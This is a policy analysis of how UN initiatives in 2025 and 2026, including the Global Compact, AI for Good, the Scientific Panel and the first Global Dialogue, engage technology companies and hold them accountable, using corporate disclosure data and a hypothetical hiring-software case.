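UNESCO's ethical impact assessment would be voluntary for a private retailer. A retailer that used it would first ask whether it needs AI to shortlist applicants. To examine the software's effects on applicants and society, the retailer would need much of the information from the vendor. Lihui Xu, who works on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, argues in the Accenture guide that such assessments should begin at the start of product development. Here that would mean before the vendor had chosen its training data.

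Probably nobody at the UN would notice the failure. The Global Compact says on its page *The Communication on Progress* that it is not responsible for the accuracy of the data members report. The retailer would lose its membership if it filed no report, but it could leave the software out of a complete report and remain a member. Neither the Digital Compact nor UNESCO's assessment provides for outside inspection of companies.

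The people involved might not notice either. Rejected applicants see only their own result, managers meet only the applicants the software ranked highly, and the vendor may never learn who got the jobs. Someone would have to compare the applicants with the people hired. That could be an analyst at the retailer, a union, a researcher or a lawyer in a discrimination case, but most of them would need data that only the two companies hold.

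### What companies disclose about their AI

The data initiative in the Navigator's list gives some idea of how often large companies report safeguards against this kind of failure. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, built it with UNESCO around the Recommendation. Their report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), presents the first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Asia has the most, with 1,279, and Africa the fewest, with 48.

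The team first gathered companies' annual reports, policies and web pages. A large language model then filled in the questionnaire using only what these documents stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The team selected more companies from industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. Within each industry, it chose companies mainly by market value and number of employees, then adjusted the list so that about 60 per cent came from developed markets. Investors could also nominate companies. The results therefore mainly describe large companies.

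| What companies disclosed | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Data protection impact assessments | 18% |
| Adherence to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
| Ethical impact assessments | 5% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

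One passage gives the share of companies that adhere to a framework as 28.7 per cent. This looks like a slip, because according to the adjacent text nearly nine in ten companies have no such commitment, which would put the share at just over one in ten. The sector figures also fit the lower number.

The hiring results are close to the invented case. The team identified 447 companies that publicly said they used AI in human resources. Only 7.4 per cent of these reported consulting staff or a process responsible for diversity and inclusion on AI projects.

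Among companies that named a framework, 53 per cent named the European Union's AI Act. The next most common were a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, at 12 per cent, and international technical standards, at 10 per cent. UNESCO's Recommendation must therefore have come no higher than 10 per cent, even though the questionnaire was built around it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO see the Act's lead as an argument for mandatory reporting. The comparison is a little unfair because companies covered by the Act must obey it whether or not they mention it, but it suggests that companies give more attention to a law with fines than to a voluntary text. The Act classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk. As its rules take effect, regulators could question a company using the invented software in the EU about documentation, human oversight and monitoring.

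The figures are a good guide to what an investor, a union or a job applicant can learn from public sources, but a poor guide to what companies do. A retailer may test its hiring software thoroughly and publish nothing about it, and a published policy may have no effect on anyone's work. Only 2.7 per cent of the sample disclosed a formal register of their AI models, but a register is an internal document that many companies would see no reason to mention. Later rounds could show trends, although companies could improve their results just by publishing more, and Berliner and Prakash found that Global Compact members tended to take easy steps of that kind.

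The data team recorded unclear cases as "insufficient information" and noted that a lack of disclosure does not prove inaction. In the Navigator, the UN Global Compact omits this caution and says that nearly 90 per cent of companies "have not committed" to a named framework and that just 5 per cent "conduct" ethical impact assessments. It also rounds the figure for human oversight policies up to 13 per cent.

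Technology companies do not seem to disclose much more. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The UN Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the 200 largest showed evidence of assessing the human rights impact of their AI.

### Action 55(c) and its Task Team

In Action 55(c) of the Pact for the Future, governments commit to encouraging companies to help with global challenges and to strengthening companies' accountability for carrying out UN frameworks. The Digital Compact is one of those frameworks, so the commitment gives governments a reason to follow up on the requests they made of technology companies, although it includes no procedure for doing so.

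The High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which is separate from the Advisory Body on AI, supported the idea. It had urged the UN to include the private sector in international agreements, which largely ignored that sector. In the third revision of the draft Pact, the second half of the commitment, numbered 59(e), was to "strengthen their accountability towards the implementation of United Nations frameworks".

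The World Benchmarking Alliance welcomed this wording but objected that governments had not explained how they would act on it. It wanted them to define what companies are responsible for under each UN agreement. A year later, *Corporate engagement and accountability and the UN’s Next Chapter* (2025) proposed instead that companies, investors, civil society, academics and policymakers draw up the definitions together, as happened with the Guiding Principles, before governments considered adopting them. The Alliance has an interest here, since it produces the kind of company assessments that such a system would need. But its basic objection is sound, because nobody can hold a company to account under a framework until someone has decided what the company must do.

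Guterres set up an Action 55(c) Task Team, which the Global Compact coordinates, to help carry out the commitment. The UN Global Compact (2026) describes the team's members only by type: business organisations, employers' groups, standards bodies, accountability organisations and UN entities. The list does not include governments, which made the commitment.

The Task Team launched a brief, *Accelerating Impact*, at the UN's SDG Business Forum in July 2026. It is based on consultations with the team's members and their stakeholders. It covers obstacles to cooperation between business and the UN, and includes recommendations for governments, the UN and companies. The Global Compact then held a closed meeting where governments discussed the findings with the team.

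The UN Global Compact's summary of the brief and its announcement of the meeting do not mention AI, which suggests that AI was not a main theme. The summary is about collaboration and does not mention accountability. The announcement includes business accountability among the aims, but the measures it describes are meant to improve partnerships and make the UN's dealings with business more consistent, and none of them checks what a company has done.

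The Global Compact is well placed to bring companies into these discussions. It is an awkward coordinator for the work on accountability, because companies pay it annual fees and its own policy rules out monitoring them. Within its existing role, it could take the modest step of asking in the Communication on Progress whether a company has assessed how its AI affects people's rights. Nobody would verify the answers, and a company could avoid the question by uploading a sustainability report instead. But a company that filled in the questionnaire, such as a retailer that uses hiring software, would at least have to decide how to answer.

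## Companies at the UN's AI meetings in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the month the Action 55(c) Task Team launched its brief, the UN held two AI events back to back in Geneva. They were the first Global Dialogue, a forum where governments discuss how to govern AI, and AI for Good, a summit where the ITU has brought companies, officials and researchers together since 2017. Companies took part in both, and neither event required them to make commitments about their conduct.

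### AI for Good

The ITU coordinates the world's use of radio spectrum and sets telecommunications standards. Its members include 194 governments and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, so it was used to dealing with industry long before it began working on AI.

The summit is part conference and part trade fair. According to the ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026), the 2026 programme included demonstrations of robots and brain-computer interfaces, contests for start-ups, and sessions on standards and policy. The ITU organises the summit with more than 50 UN partners, and Switzerland co-convenes it.

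The ITU also develops standards for AI. By July 2025 it had published more than 150 and was working on another 100, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation*. At the 2026 summit, the ITU announced a group that will work on how to identify AI agents and hold them accountable. Companies can help write such standards, and they don't have to follow them unless a government or customer requires it. The ITU runs the AI Skills Coalition, whose 70 partners offer more than 200 courses in 13 languages. The ITU also works with Google to teach students and teachers about AI and robotics.

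Companies can attend the summit, exhibit at it or sponsor it. ITU's sponsorship brochure for the 2025 summit priced the top package at 250,000 Swiss francs. The package included a slot on the main stage, a welcome address at the speakers' reception, one seat at a lunch with UN leaders and two seats at a lunch on AI governance. The organisers also offered to help the sponsor arrange up to three meetings with other participants. Sponsoring the gala dinner cost 130,000 francs and included a speech to the guests. Ordinary visitors got in free in 2025, but ITU introduced a fee in 2026, with exemptions for governments, UN agencies and civil society groups.

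Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, were the top sponsors in 2026. Google, Lenovo and TikTok paid for smaller packages, and the Japanese and South Korean governments were also sponsors. Companies were a minority of participants in 2024, when industry accounted for 18 per cent and start-ups and small firms for another 10 per cent. But a sponsor can buy time with senior officials that a small charity probably could not afford.

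Members of the Global Compact also pay a fee, but they pledge to work towards the Ten Principles and have to report every year. The AI for Good packages give sponsors publicity and access, and include no pledge about how they develop or use AI. A company could therefore sponsor the summit for years without telling the UN anything about the effects of its products.

It is unclear whether the Global Compact is one of the summit's UN partners. The 2025 brochure lists 29 UN bodies and related agencies that attend, and the Global Compact is not among them, but the list is only a selection.

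### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote at AI for Good on 8 July 2025. She planned to argue that companies use talk of "AI for social good" as a shield. *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025) includes her account of what happened that morning.

About two hours before the talk, the organisers told her that she could not go on stage with her slides as they were. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide opposing the use of AI for war crimes, which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could speak only if she removed it or added hundreds of other logos, but eventually let her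 keep it.

The ITU's response appeared in Coda, a news site that published a version of Birhane's account. The ITU said speakers were welcome to share "their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society", but did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. She later gave the full talk at MozFest, as she explained on the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

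Birhane has given the only detailed account, though the ITU had an obvious opportunity to contradict it. Her account does not show that a company asked for the changes. Some of the changes concerned Israel, and a UN agency may have had diplomatic reasons for wanting those. Diplomatic reasons would not explain why the organisers objected less to the logos if there were hundreds of them. Microsoft, Google and Cisco all supported the 2026 summit, and an organiser that raises money from such companies has a reason to avoid embarrassing them even if they never ask.

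Executives gained a more formal role in 2026. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame would lead a new AI for Good Global Commission. Its 44 founding members include the heads of Accenture, Qualcomm, Vodafone and the AI developer Cohere, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*.

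The ITU provides the secretariat. Its *Strategic Overview* lists the subjects the Commission will study, including trust in AI, the concentration of computing power and data, and the effect of generative AI on young people's learning. The executives know a good deal about these subjects, but several also sell the technology. Accenture, which wrote the AI guide with the Global Compact, now takes part in both programmes.

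### The Scientific Panel and its members' company ties

In the Digital Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set the rules for both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers only non-military AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may add briefs on particular themes. The report has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the members could tell governments that the evidence for some risk is strong, but not which law to pass in response.

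The Panel also works from existing research. The resolution gives it no power to inspect AI systems or demand information from the companies that build them. Those companies have much of the newest evidence about their own models, and the Panel can use only what they or outside researchers choose to share.

People who work for companies may join the Panel. The resolution excludes only UN employees, and Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from the private sector, among other places. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence, and must keep doing so if appointed. No more than two members may have the same affiliation.

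These rules are sensible, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it does not specify when a member with an interest in a subject should withdraw from drafting. It is stricter about money, allowing companies to donate to the Panel and the Global Dialogue only if the contributions are public.

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank as a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole rather than on each member individually. The British representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

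### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments discuss AI with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. The topics in the resolution include human rights, accountability and human oversight. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions. Its two co-chairs write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate the text.

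The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the convention centre that also hosted AI for Good. The ITU and UNESCO led the secretariat, with ODET and the Secretary-General's office. The Global Compact had no part in it. Before the session, governments, companies and others sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN (2026).

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog. Other counts are lower. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, spoke of about 2,200 participants at a meeting the next day. The higher figures may include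 people who registered but did not attend, or who followed online.

On the first day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented a preliminary report, written in three months. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that AI's abilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reported the central warning that nobody can currently guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Panel also found a growing gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage its risks, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This finding concerns developers at least as much as governments, because developers do much of the work of managing those risks.

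The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" listed in the co-chairs' summary. Participants saw AI as promising and wide-ranging in its effects. They wanted to narrow the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. They thought human rights, particularly the protection of children, mattered at every stage of an AI system's life. They also agreed that no government, company or institution could govern AI alone, but these four areas give companies little guidance on what to do differently.

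The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may produce something firmer. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Under resolution 79/325, they must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Digital Compact. Governments could use those consultations to be more specific about what they expect of companies. During the review, they may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

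### What business asked for

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) coordinated a joint statement from business for the first Dialogue. ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) contains seven requests to governments:

1. Invest in energy, broadband, data centres and cloud services, especially in poorer countries.
2. Widen access to computing power and good data, and let data flow across borders with suitable protection.
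3. Teach people to use AI and train workers.
4. Support local start-ups, small firms and researchers.
5. Adopt flexible rules that are proportionate to risk and compatible between countries.
6. Work with companies and experts on common ways to test AI for safety, disclose information and give users redress.
7. Put partnerships between government and business at the centre of efforts to spread AI.

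The case for compatible rules is good. A company that sells the same product in fifty countries may have to document it in fifty ways without making it any safer, and small firms can least afford this. Common testing methods would also let outsiders compare companies' results. But the business groups want "market-driven standards", which would give companies a large part in writing the rules, and compatible rules can still be weak.

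The groups argue that legal duties should fall on whoever is best placed to manage a particular risk, with liability shared along the supply chain. For the hiring software in the earlier example, the vendor would presumably answer for its training data and the retailer for relying on the rankings. This is reasonable in principle, but each company could claim that the other was better placed to notice the problem unless the law specified who had to check what.

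The statement does not mention human rights, due diligence or the Guiding Principles. Companies describe what they already do, such as training workers and building infrastructure, and say they are ready to continue. They make no new commitment that someone could later check.

The statement exists in at least two versions. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on the website of the African technology alliance AfICTA, lacks the request on safety and the passage on liability, and instead has a request for policies on which data AI systems may use. Its footer is dated June, so it may be an earlier draft.

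Neither version mentions the Global Compact or lists any signatories, so the statement does not show which companies or associations supported it. The UN's summaries of the Dialogue do not mention the programme either, and it is not on the list of organisers of a day of related meetings on 8 July. Its staff may have attended or spoken in a session, but these accounts contain no evidence that it signed the statement, spoke or held an event.

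Some business groups also made their own submissions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body, wanted the Dialogue to focus on practices that reduce fragmentation and on barriers to the use of AI (CCIA, 2026).

### Access, rights and sovereignty

Like the business groups, developing countries wanted wider access to AI, but they also wanted to be more than customers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A country that rents all its AI from abroad has little influence over what the systems do or what they cost. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress. The co-chairs took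 up part of this argument when they wrote that countries need to build capacity as well as gain access.

In an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns think that access is the theme most likely to lead to commitments. They see much less agreement on human rights, and conclude that governments are divided over the need for a global approach based on them. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), or a group of governments that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law.

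This is useful evidence of priorities but weaker evidence of opposition. Statements at such meetings are short, and a bloc's statement contains only what all its members will accept. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it in the General Assembly that February, yet it raised human rights when it spoke for itself. Governments had also accepted extensive language on human rights in the Digital Compact. Still, if large groups of countries leave human rights out when they list their priorities, companies have less reason to expect those countries to press them on due diligence.

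In a joint report on the Dialogue, rights groups asked governments to require every company involved in making or using an AI system to carry out due diligence and impact assessments before the system goes into use. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says they also wanted bans on some uses, including biometric mass surveillance and social scoring.

Many of them met on 8 July for the day of related meetings described in Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Of the 180 people there, 70 came from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants called for duties on developers to keep AI systems controllable, and for workable rules on liability and remedy. They also complained that nobody could see how contributions to the Dialogue affected its results. This criticism is fair, since the process collected 1,500 submissions and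 ended in a summary by two people. However, negotiating every line with governments might have produced an even vaguer text.

The United States opposed the UN's role in governing AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the American representative called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. A week later Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI adoption.

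That argument would be stronger against an agency with powers of inspection. The Panel can only report and the Dialogue can only discuss, so neither can stop a company from releasing a product. But discussion can lead to rules later, so a government that opposes such rules has some reason to object early. The American position also makes the United States unlikely to turn the Digital Compact's requests into legal duties for the many large AI developers based there. Microsoft and Google still sponsored the UN's AI for Good in the same week as the Dialogue.

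### Two direct approaches to companies

Two other UN initiatives in 2026 dealt with companies more directly. On 23 June, at London Climate Action Week, Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He called on the main AI developers to measure and publish the environmental impact of their data centres, including their use of energy, water and land. He also urged them to run the centres entirely on renewable energy by 2030.

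PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI's Environmental Footprint* (2026) describes the initiative as voluntary. Guterres launched it as Secretary-General, but the report does not name an office that will run it or check the figures. The figures are still easier to verify than most of what the UN asks of AI companies, because suppliers meter electricity and water and keep their own records, which an auditor could compare with a company's figures. The Global Compact already asks its members about emissions, so its yearly questionnaire would be a natural place to collect some of this data.

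The UN human rights office runs the second initiative with BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies. The partners launched it in Geneva just after the Dialogue, as part of the office's B-Tech project, whose guidance the Navigator already lists. They want to give the teams that design AI products practical tools for due diligence, and to help civil society groups take part while a product is still being designed.

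The work covers products that companies build by adapting a general AI model, such as hiring software based on a large language model. Participants at the launch wanted developers to treat representative data as necessary for scientific validity and to write human rights requirements into technical specifications.

Small companies may find this difficult. At another B-Tech session that day, participants noted that start-ups often depend on large technology companies for models, computing power and data, and have few staff for due diligence. They suggested that the large companies share testing tools and expertise. The Global Network Initiative reports that B-Tech and BSR plan to release a practical guide in early 2027. The guide will be voluntary, but customers could require companies to follow it as part of a contract.
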